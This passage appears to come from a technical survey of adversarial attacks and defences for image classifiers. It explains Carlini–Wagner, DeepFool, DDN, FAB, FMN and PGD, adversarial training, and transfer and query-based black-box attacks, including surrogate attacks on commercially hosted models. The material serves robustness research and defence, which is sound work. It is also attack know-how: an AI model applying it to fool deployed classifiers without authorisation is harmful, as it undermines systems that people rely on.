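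The attack uses the Adam optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each variable based on running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but Adam found them much faster. Carlini and Wagner ran Adam for 10,000 steps at each of 20 values of c when they compared losses. To reduce the risk of a poor local solution, the attack can restart from random points around the image, no further from it than the best adversarial example found so far.

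### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

The ℓ0 distance counts changed pixels, so it stays constant when an already changed pixel takes a different value. Its gradient therefore gives no direction for the search, and Carlini and Wagner run their ℓ2 attack repeatedly instead. After each success, they multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed. They restore the least useful pixel to its original value, fix it there, and rerun the attack from the previous solution. When the ℓ2 attack fails, they keep the last set of pixels that worked, though a smaller set may exist. JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them.

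The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm acts only on the largest change. If the attack has changed one pixel by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the penalty reduces only the first, while the loss may increase the second until it is larger. The penalty then switches to the second pixel, and the search can go back and forth without progress. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on the part of every change that exceeds a threshold τ, which reduces all the large changes together. They start with τ = 1, lower it by 10% each time every change is below it, and stop when the search can no longer keep every change below τ.

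### Results with and without distillation

Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at T = 100 and attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. No earlier attack found adversarial examples on these networks. All three new attacks succeeded on every image for both ordinary and distilled networks. The table gives the average perturbation for a randomly chosen target class.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
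|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

JSMA had almost always failed on a distilled MNIST network when allowed to change 112 pixels, while the new ℓ0 attack needed to change only 19 on average. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no robustness. This slightly overstates the result for CIFAR-10, where distillation increased the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances by about 80%. The perturbations were still tiny, since an ℓ2 length of 0.60 on a CIFAR-10 image is a root-mean-square change of about 3 of the 255 steps in an image file.

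They also repeated the original temperature experiment on MNIST. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as T rose from 1 to 100, as Papernot's group had reported. But the average distance found by the new ℓ2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05), so raising the temperature had made JSMA fail without moving the adversarial examples further from the original inputs.

A weak attack can also mislead researchers about what a network has learned. Earlier researchers had used JSMA to alter an all-black image until a network classified it as a chosen digit, and a person could recognise the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner achieved the same classifications with smaller perturbations, none of which looked like a digit.

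The new attacks improved on older ones much more in ℓ0 and ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. On ordinary networks, the ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks found perturbations between two and ten times smaller than the best earlier attacks. In ℓ∞, the strongest earlier attack was an iterative version of FGSM, which Carlini and Wagner ran at many budgets to find the smallest that worked. Both attacks always succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For random targets, iterative FGSM's average distances were 0.19 and 0.014, against 0.16 and 0.013 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterative FGSM found slightly smaller perturbations. With a search over budgets, it was thus almost as good at finding minimum-norm perturbations in ℓ∞. Single-step FGSM reached a random target only about half the time.

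### DeepFool

The Carlini–Wagner attack spends much of its time searching for c. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had already described a minimum-norm attack that does not need such a constant. It relies on the fact that the nearest boundary point of a linear classifier has a formula. For a score s with weights w, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is

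δ = −s·w/‖w‖₂².

In the running example, this is −(1.4/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.168, −0.224), the exact answer, in one step.

On a neural network, DeepFool replaces the score with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the class changes. With several classes, it moves to the nearest approximate boundary at each step. It computes the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the two classes' outputs by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to make sure the input crosses the boundary.

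For ℓ∞, the formula becomes −s·sign(w)/‖w‖₁. This is the FGSM direction with a calculated step length, and in the linear example it gives the minimum of 0.2.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's length, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than 50. On GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19%.

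DeepFool finds a nearby boundary point, but not necessarily the nearest one. Suppose a classifier predicts class A when x₁x₂ is greater than 0.1, and the input is (0.8, 0.5). DeepFool moves to (0.631, 0.230), then to (0.608, 0.167), and in a third step practically reaches the curved boundary at (0.608, 0.165). This point is 0.387 from the original input, whereas the nearest boundary point is 0.370 away. DeepFool chooses the shortest step from the current point at each stage, without trying to stay close to the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

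They also showed that a coarse attack can distort the assessment of a defence. They gave a CIFAR-10 network extra training on FGSM examples and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. The gain looked larger when measured with FGSM than with DeepFool, and FGSM did not reveal that the first pass had made the network less robust.

### Decoupled direction and norm

Rony's group wanted perturbations as small as those of the Carlini–Wagner attack at a cost low enough for use during training. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no penalty on distance and therefore no c. It keeps a current length ε for the perturbation and repeats four operations:

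1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, scale it to a fixed step length, and add it to δ.
2. Reduce ε by 5% if the current image fools the network, or increase it by 5% if it does not.
3. Rescale δ to length ε, which puts the new image on a sphere around the original.
4. Clip the pixels to their valid range.

The gradient thus determines only the direction, while the length depends on whether the current image fools the network. Scaling the gradient also solves a problem with cross-entropy, whose gradient can grow by several orders of magnitude between the original image and the boundary. Scaling would not help on a distilled network if the computer had already rounded the gradient to zero.

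On the linear classifier, the first step finds the right direction, and later steps only adjust the length. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, ε starts at 1, rises to 1.05 because the original image is correctly classified, and then falls by 5% per step. The attack still succeeds at 0.291 but fails at 0.277, and after that it alternates between success and failure. An increase followed by a decrease multiplies ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful lengths slowly approach 0.28. On a network, the steps also turn δ towards directions in which the boundary is closer.

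Rony and colleagues reported that 100 DDN steps came within 5% of the Carlini–Wagner distance on MNIST, where the older attack used about 54,000 gradient computations. On ImageNet, 100 DDN steps took less than 10 minutes for 1,000 images, with a 99.6% success rate and an average distance of 0.38. The Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours and averaged 0.47, so its extra computation did not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

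The differences were larger on an MNIST network that another group, led by Aleksander Madry, had trained on adversarial examples. Rony's group measured its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5:

| Attack | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 93.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 73.0% |
| DDN | 69.9% |
| Smallest perturbation from any of the three | 67.3% |

DeepFool alone would have overestimated this network's robustness by at least 26 percentage points. Even DDN, the strongest of the three attacks here, missed some adversarial examples that the others found.

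### Boundary-following and adaptive budgets

Later attacks mostly change particular parts of DeepFool and DDN. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) addresses DeepFool's tendency to drift. Its attack, FAB, finds the points on the approximate boundary nearest to the current image and to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two. In the example with the curved boundary, suppose we approximate the boundary with a straight line at DeepFool's final point. The point on that line nearest to the original input is 0.374 away from the input and already across the true boundary, so one such correction removes most of DeepFool's excess distance.

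FAB also takes the limits on pixel values into account when it computes these nearest points, whereas DeepFool in effect ignores them and clips the result afterwards. Whenever FAB finds an adversarial example, it moves 10% of the way back to the original image and continues from there, which lets it follow the boundary to points closer to the original.

The attack has no step size to tune. Each distance is a logit gap divided by the length of a gradient, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. For the linear classifier scaled up by 100, the distance is still 140/500 = 0.28. The same would be true of DeepFool on logits, but Carlini and Wagner found that DeepFool failed on distilled networks because the gradients of the probabilities were zero.

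The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extends DDN from ℓ2 to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. DDN always rescales the perturbation δ to length exactly ε, which works badly for norms whose smallest perturbations leave most pixels unchanged. FMN treats ε as an upper limit and corrects δ only if its norm exceeds that limit. For ℓ0, the correction keeps the ε largest changes and removes the rest.

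FMN also replaces cross-entropy with the difference between logits, and it changes ε by smaller amounts as the search proceeds. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets ε using DeepFool's linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. On the linear classifier, this gives 1.4/5 = 0.28 immediately. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later version that also optimises the attack's settings, starts with no limit on the perturbation so that it can explore freely in the first steps.

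*σ-zero* (2024) addresses the ℓ0 problem, which Carlini and Wagner had solved by removing pixels one at a time. It replaces the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient. For example, with σ = 0.001, the function δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) is 0 for an unchanged pixel, 0.09 for a change of 0.01 and 0.91 for a change of 0.1, so its sum over all pixels roughly counts the substantial changes. The attack also sets small changes to zero, using a threshold that it adjusts during the search to balance misclassification against the number of changed pixels.

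DDN and FMN share features with both gradient-based and optimisation-based attacks. They step along the input gradient and correct the result to respect a limit on size, as PGD does, but they solve the minimum-norm problem, like L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner, which are usually classed as optimisation-based. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks* counts all the minimum-norm attacks it compares as gradient-based, including Carlini–Wagner, and sorts them by how they control the distance: with a penalty, as Carlini–Wagner does, by moving along the boundary, as FAB does, or with an adjustable limit, as DDN does. The adjustable limit is a small addition to a fixed-budget attack, since FMN with ε held fixed is projected gradient descent.

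## Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps the maximum perturbation size fixed and uses every step to increase the loss. It developed from FGSM, and researchers soon used it to train networks as well as test them, because a network can learn from the examples an attack produces.

### From one step to many

FGSM computes one gradient and moves by the whole budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split this movement into small steps and computed a new gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at the original image and repeats

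xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where the clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. They set the step α to one of the 255 levels in an image file. For a budget of 8 levels they took 10 steps, enough to reach the edge of the budget with two to spare.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on Inception v3, a large network, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but increasing the budget hardly helped until it exceeded 32 levels. BIM did more damage at every budget below 48. A version of BIM that targets the class with the lowest predicted probability made the network misclassify most images at fairly small budgets.

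A one-dimensional example shows why a larger budget may not help FGSM. Let m(δ) be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so that a negative margin means a misclassification. Suppose that

m(δ) = 0.1 − δ + 1.2δ²

and that the budget is 1. At δ = 0 the margin falls as δ grows, so every attack that follows the gradient begins by increasing δ.

| Attack | Perturbation δ | Margin |
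|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 0.3 |
| PGD, one step of 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.075 |
| PGD, two steps of 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Exact fixed-budget solution | 0.417 | −0.108 |
| Exact minimum-norm solution | 0.116 | 0 |

FGSM oversteps the dip and lands where the network is further from misclassifying the input than it was at the start. An attack with steps of 0.25 succeeds on its first step. Its second step takes it to 0.5, where the gradient has the opposite sign, so it turns back and then alternates between 0.25 and 0.5. A smaller step would bring it closer to the lowest point.

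FGSM fails here with a budget of 1 but would have succeeded with 0.5, even though the larger budget allows all the same perturbations and more. The same anomaly occurs in real networks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, ran a one-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3 network and measured an accuracy of 27.2% at a budget of 8 levels and 29.5% at 16. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples at 16.

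Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the iterative attack the form that most researchers now use:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Add α times the sign of the input gradient.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region, which for ℓ∞ means the same clipping as in BIM.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
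5. Restart from other random points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds.

PGD differs from BIM only in its random start and restarts, and the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that researchers also call iterative FGSM a PGD method. PGD is named after a standard algorithm for constrained optimisation. It is thus both the usual example of a gradient-based attack and a general-purpose optimiser applied to an explicit problem. Mądry's group could run it on Carlini and Wagner's logit loss by changing one line of the objective.

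### The attack inside the training objective

Goodfellow's group had designed FGSM to produce training examples. Mądry and colleagues put this kind of training into a single objective. With θ for the network's weights, adversarial training seeks

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. For each batch, the training program attacks the images using the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure when δ is the exact worst case and the loss is smooth, because the gradient at x + δ is then a correct direction for the outer problem. Neither condition holds for a real network under PGD, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

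The choice of attack therefore affects the defence. In the quadratic example, FGSM would supply the image at δ = 1, where the margin is three times its starting value. The update would have little to correct, so the dip would remain. PGD would instead supply an image from inside the dip.

Fixed-budget attacks dominate adversarial training mainly because they require less computation. According to *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), an attack with N steps makes training about N times as slow. Seven or ten steps are practical, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack can take tens of thousands. The defender has also chosen ε in advance, and the objective requires correct answers only within that limit. A minimum-norm attack would use most of its computation to locate each boundary exactly, including boundaries that already lie outside the budget.

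The exception is DDN, the fast minimum-norm attack from the previous section. Rony's group trained networks on images that DDN had moved just across the boundary. In the quadratic example, this means δ slightly above 0.116 instead of δ at the bottom of the dip. The group also capped the length of the perturbation, so even this kind of training uses a chosen budget. When the boundary lies beyond the cap, the training image stops at the cap and the network still classifies it correctly.

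### How universal PGD is

The inner problem has many local maxima, so PGD's result could easily have depended on where it started. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the final losses fell within a narrow range with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, so PGD was finding many different perturbations that raised the loss by almost the same amount.

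On this basis they proposed PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning one that uses only gradients. They conjectured that no other first-order attack would find a much higher loss, so a network trained to resist PGD would resist the others too.

They trained an MNIST network against 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3 and a CIFAR-10 network against 7-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The table gives each network's accuracy on test images.

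| Test attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one run (40 steps for MNIST, 20 for CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

For comparison, FGSM cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. Network size also mattered. Small networks that could learn the digits in ordinary training learned nothing when trained on PGD examples and gave every image the same class. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the decision boundary, which has to go around a whole box of possible images instead of a single point.

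These results showed that PGD training gives real protection against the attacks of the time. They gave weaker support for the claim that PGD is a universal first-order attack. On MNIST, more steps and restarts lowered the measured accuracy by almost four points, so a single run had missed adversarial examples even though the losses from different runs were tightly concentrated. When an image is close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss can determine whether an attack succeeds. Mądry's group also acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

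The conjecture also depends on the loss, and the first section showed that a high cross-entropy does not guarantee a misclassification. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, found an example on a trained network. One altered version of an image was still classified correctly with a loss of 1.196, while another within the same budget was misclassified with a loss of 1.057. If all 100,000 runs optimise the same unsuitable objective, they can reach similar loss values and still all fail to find an adversarial example that exists.

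A well-behaved loss curve is weak evidence of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD's path on 3,000 images for each of several small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies. The number of steps PGD took before the first misclassification distinguished these networks better.

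### Training with a single step

Before PGD training, researchers had hoped that training on one-step attacks would be enough. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with batches in which half the images came from a one-step attack. They drew a new perturbation budget for each image, because networks trained at one budget became robust only to that budget. Accuracy under the same one-step attack at a budget of 16 levels rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the 77.6% on unaltered images. But under the iterative version of the attack, the trained network scored 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary one. Training on iterative examples did not help, and they suspected that it needed much larger networks. A few months later, Mądry's group succeeded in training on iterative examples, using much smaller images.

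Networks trained on FGSM examples also classified FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images, an effect Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and its single step changes the image so regularly that the network can learn to infer the label from the change. The effect disappeared in their tests when the attack took many steps or did not use the true label.

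*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without true labels, which needs a different explanation. In its experiments, the gradients of clean and perturbed images became slightly negatively correlated over a range of budgets, so a step meant to raise the loss could lower it. The same happens with the quadratic margin, which FGSM's step raises from 0.1 to 0.3.

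Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training could work after all if each attack started from a random point. They tested CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with 50 steps, 10 restarts and a maximum perturbation of 8/255. All the runs below used the same fast-training techniques.

| Training attack | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
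| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free" training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

"Free" training, an earlier method, repeats each batch several times and uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. Wong's group described training with random-start FGSM as just as effective as PGD training. Its accuracy under attack matched the 45.8% that Mądry's group had reported after 80 hours of training, though Mądry's group used a different architecture and a weaker test attack. PGD training with the same accelerations scored 4.6 percentage points higher than random-start FGSM.

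The zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses during training while accuracy under FGSM stays high. The network has learned to be correct at the corners of the allowed region, where FGSM always lands, but not between them. Stopping the training early partly prevents this. Training with FGSM from the original image then gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.14% on unaltered images.

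Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong's group thought that it gave the network more varied examples. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit to shorter perturbations, over which FGSM's straight-line approximation is more accurate. With a random start and a step of ε, half the entries end at the limit and the rest are spread evenly between zero and the limit, so the average change is 0.75ε. With a step of 2ε, every entry ends at the limit, as it would without the random start. Training collapsed at this setting in Wong's table.

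*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead credits the network's ability to recover. In one experiment, training ran without the random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began. The network regained its robustness each time, while Wong's method overfitted permanently after about 15,000 batches.

Both accounts fit later evidence that the random start mostly delays the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Larger budgets are harder still. At 16/255, random-start FGSM training reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD in the 2020 study of perturbation length, against 30.65% for PGD training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests N-FGSM, a newer one-step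 method that adds stronger noise, on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was within about a point of PGD training's at budgets up to 16/255 but fell to zero at 32/255, where PGD training still had 4%.

PGD training has a milder problem, known as robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the usual pattern in a network trained with 10-step PGD. Robust accuracy on test images jumps when the learning rate first drops, at the 100th epoch, and then declines as training continues.

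### The cost in accuracy and the limits of protection

Mądry's CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wanted to control this loss. They split the robust error into two parts: images that the network misclassifies anyway, and images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

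L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. In the second, D measures how far the attack can move the network's output probabilities, whether or not they were correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

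For the linear classifier from the first section, the loss on the unaltered input is 0.22. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 reduces the probability of the correct class from 0.80 to 0.67. The divergence between the two predictions is 0.044. With 1/λ = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.22 + 6 × 0.044 = 0.49. Mądry's objective would use only the loss on the attacked input, which is 0.40.

TRADES needs a random start because the gradient of its divergence is zero at the original image, where the two outputs are identical and the divergence is at its minimum. PGD could never leave that point, so Zhang and colleagues add a little noise before the first step.

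The weight 1/λ sets the balance between robust and ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with a weight of 6 reached 56.6% under 20-step PGD and 84.9% on unaltered images, compared with 47.0% and 87.3% for Mądry's network. The robust accuracy reported for TRADES may be somewhat overstated, because *Auto-ART* (2026) cites later work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES produced misleading gradients under some settings.

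Zhang's group also built an example in which accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. Inputs lie on a line, and the correct label switches every ε. A perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can push every input into the neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50%. The example depends on a perturbation budget large enough to change the true class, so some of the perfect classifier's robust errors are correct labels for the perturbed inputs.

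Adversarial training still substantially reduces ordinary accuracy on real data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. In the ℓ∞ setting, ordinary accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one, and with exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 figure fell to 14.0. Only two of the robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

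Adversarial training protects mainly against the norm and budget used in training. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 limits the change in each value to about 0.03, so it does not cover an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 that puts most of its change into a few pixels. An ℓ2 perturbation is certain to fit within the ℓ∞ budget only if its length is at most about 0.03. A network may generalise to perturbations outside the budget, but the training objective does not require this.

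Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, kept fairly good accuracy under ℓ2 PGD even at a budget of 4.5. Rony's group measured 67.3% accuracy on an MNIST network from Mądry's group at a budget of only 1.5, which suggests that PGD had overestimated the protection. Even in ℓ∞, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the test budget passed the 0.3 used in training.

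### More data and larger networks

More training images are an obvious remedy for robust overfitting, and image generators can supply them in any number. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined TRADES with images from a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which reused their CIFAR-10 images, describes the method. The generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Wang's group generated five million images and kept the million that a trained classifier labelled most confidently. Generated images made up 70% of the training data in each pass.

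On CIFAR-100, training on more data improved both sides of the trade-off compared with earlier work, raising robust accuracy by 8 points to 42.67% and ordinary accuracy by almost 12 points to 75.22%. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images from sources of different quality, and fitted the loss with

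L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. B and E depend on the quality of the images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The fit showed that earlier work had balanced network size and data inefficiently. With a better balance and 300 million generated images, they reached 74% on CIFAR-10.

Later gains on this benchmark have been small. In Bunzel's comparison from July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network is MeanSparse, with 75.28%, though the list includes no networks published after 2024. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still starts from Wang's method and calls it the state of the art. It also trains the classifier to form internal representations similar to the diffusion model's, and reports consistent improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

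The scaling fit suggests that size alone will not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, and that approaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Their best network needed just over 10²¹. The prediction is uncertain because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, and a better training method would change the curve.

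In a small study, Bartoldson's group also showed people the images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the group's best network. People gave the original label to only about 90% of them. The attack had changed the rest enough that the original label no longer fitted. For example, people no longer recognised one horse as a horse. The share may be specific to robust networks, since the group cites earlier research in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. But a benchmark counts a network as wrong when it agrees with people about such images, so a robust accuracy of 100% at 8/255 would not be a sensible goal.

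## Transfer attacks and attacks by query

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack need the input gradient of the network they attack, which an outsider rarely has. An outsider can instead craft an adversarial example on their own model, called a surrogate, and submit it to the target. This works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. If the attacker can query the target, they can also estimate the gradient from its outputs or search for an adversarial example without using gradients.

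Transfer attacks are defined by what the attacker can access rather than by a particular algorithm. The attacker can run any white-box attack on the surrogate because they have its weights.

### Examples that fool a second network

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second half, then made minimum-norm adversarial examples for each network and tested them on the others. The table shows the error rates on the examples made for the first network.

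| Change to the image (root-mean-square size) | First network | Different size, same half | Same size, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm perturbation (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbation, scaled up to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The paper concludes that a relatively large fraction of examples transfer even between networks with no training images in common. That conclusion is generous for the unscaled perturbations, since 5.9% is not far above the 2.4% that noise of similar size produced. The scaled perturbations are better evidence, because they point in the same direction and are only about 60% longer, yet fooled the third network seven times as often as the unscaled ones. Evidently the direction found on the first network was useful against the others, but a perturbation just long enough to cross the first network's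 boundary was too short to fool them reliably.

### Training a surrogate from the target's answers

Szegedy's group had plenty of training data for every network. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker with a handful of images and no knowledge of the target except the labels it returns. Their attacker builds a surrogate as follows:

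1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them, and train the surrogate on the answers.
3. For every image x in the set, create a new one, x + λ·sign(∇ₓF_y(x)), where F_y is the surrogate's probability for the label y that the target gave.
4. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

The third step chooses new images along directions that change the surrogate's output, because the target's labels are informative there. When the researchers chose the images by adding random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

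In the linear example with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.4, a step of λ = 0.1 takes the input (0.6, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.6), deeper into class A. A step of −0.1 takes it to (0.5, 0.4), closer to the boundary that the surrogate has to copy. This may be part of why switching the sign of λ every few rounds raised the agreement between surrogate and target on test digits from 78% to 89%. Papernot's group gave a different explanation, that steps in one direction eventually push images out of the valid range. The set of images doubles in each round, so ten rounds starting from 100 images would take 102,400 queries. Extending only a random sample in the later rounds reduced this to 3,600.

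The group then ran FGSM on the surrogates with ε = 0.3 and sent the resulting images to models hosted by three companies. A MetaMind network misclassified 84.24% of them. When the attacker started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but the MetaMind network still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial images. With 800 queries and a logistic regression surrogate, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% and Google's 88.94%.

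These models were digit classifiers that each service had trained on MNIST data uploaded by Papernot and colleagues, not the companies' own products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) draws the same distinction between the Google service in this experiment, which customers train on their own data, and Google Cloud Vision, which Google trained on its data. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, a type that FGSM breaks easily.

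Papernot's group found that transfer at ε = 0.4 ranged from 43% to 76% across surrogate architectures. It was highest when the surrogate had the target's exact architecture, although the group described the effect of architecture as limited. The choice of attack mattered less, since FGSM and the saliency-map attack JSMA transferred about equally well for perturbations of comparable size.

### Why examples transfer

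Suppose the linear classifier is now the surrogate and the target has the score 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.4. The target also assigns (0.6, 0.5) to class A, with a score of 1.5, and its boundary is 1.5/5 = 0.30 away in ℓ2. The attacker sees only the surrogate, so they move the input in the direction opposite to its weights, (3, 4). Each unit moved lowers the target's score by 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, compared with 5 if the attacker used the target's own gradient. The target's classification therefore changes at a distance of 1.5/4.8 = 0.3125.

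In general, moving a distance d against the surrogate's gradient lowers a linear target's score by

d · ‖w‖₂ · cos θ,

where w is the target's weight vector and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. Here cos θ is 0.96. Transfer is thus easier when the gradients are aligned and when the target is sensitive, meaning that its score changes steeply with the input.

The surrogate's complexity also affects how well attacks transfer to a neural network. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) summarises work by Demontis and colleagues, which found that transfer improves when the surrogate's gradients align with the target's and the surrogate's loss varies smoothly. If the loss is jagged, its gradient depends partly on chance details of the surrogate's training that another network will not share. *RobustBlack* also cites research in which simpler, shallower surrogates produced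 more transferable examples.

Szegedy's results are consistent with this but don't isolate it. Examples made for a linear classifier with a very heavy weight penalty fooled two sigmoid networks about 48% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for examples made for a lightly penalised classifier. But the heavily penalised classifier also required perturbations more than twice as large.

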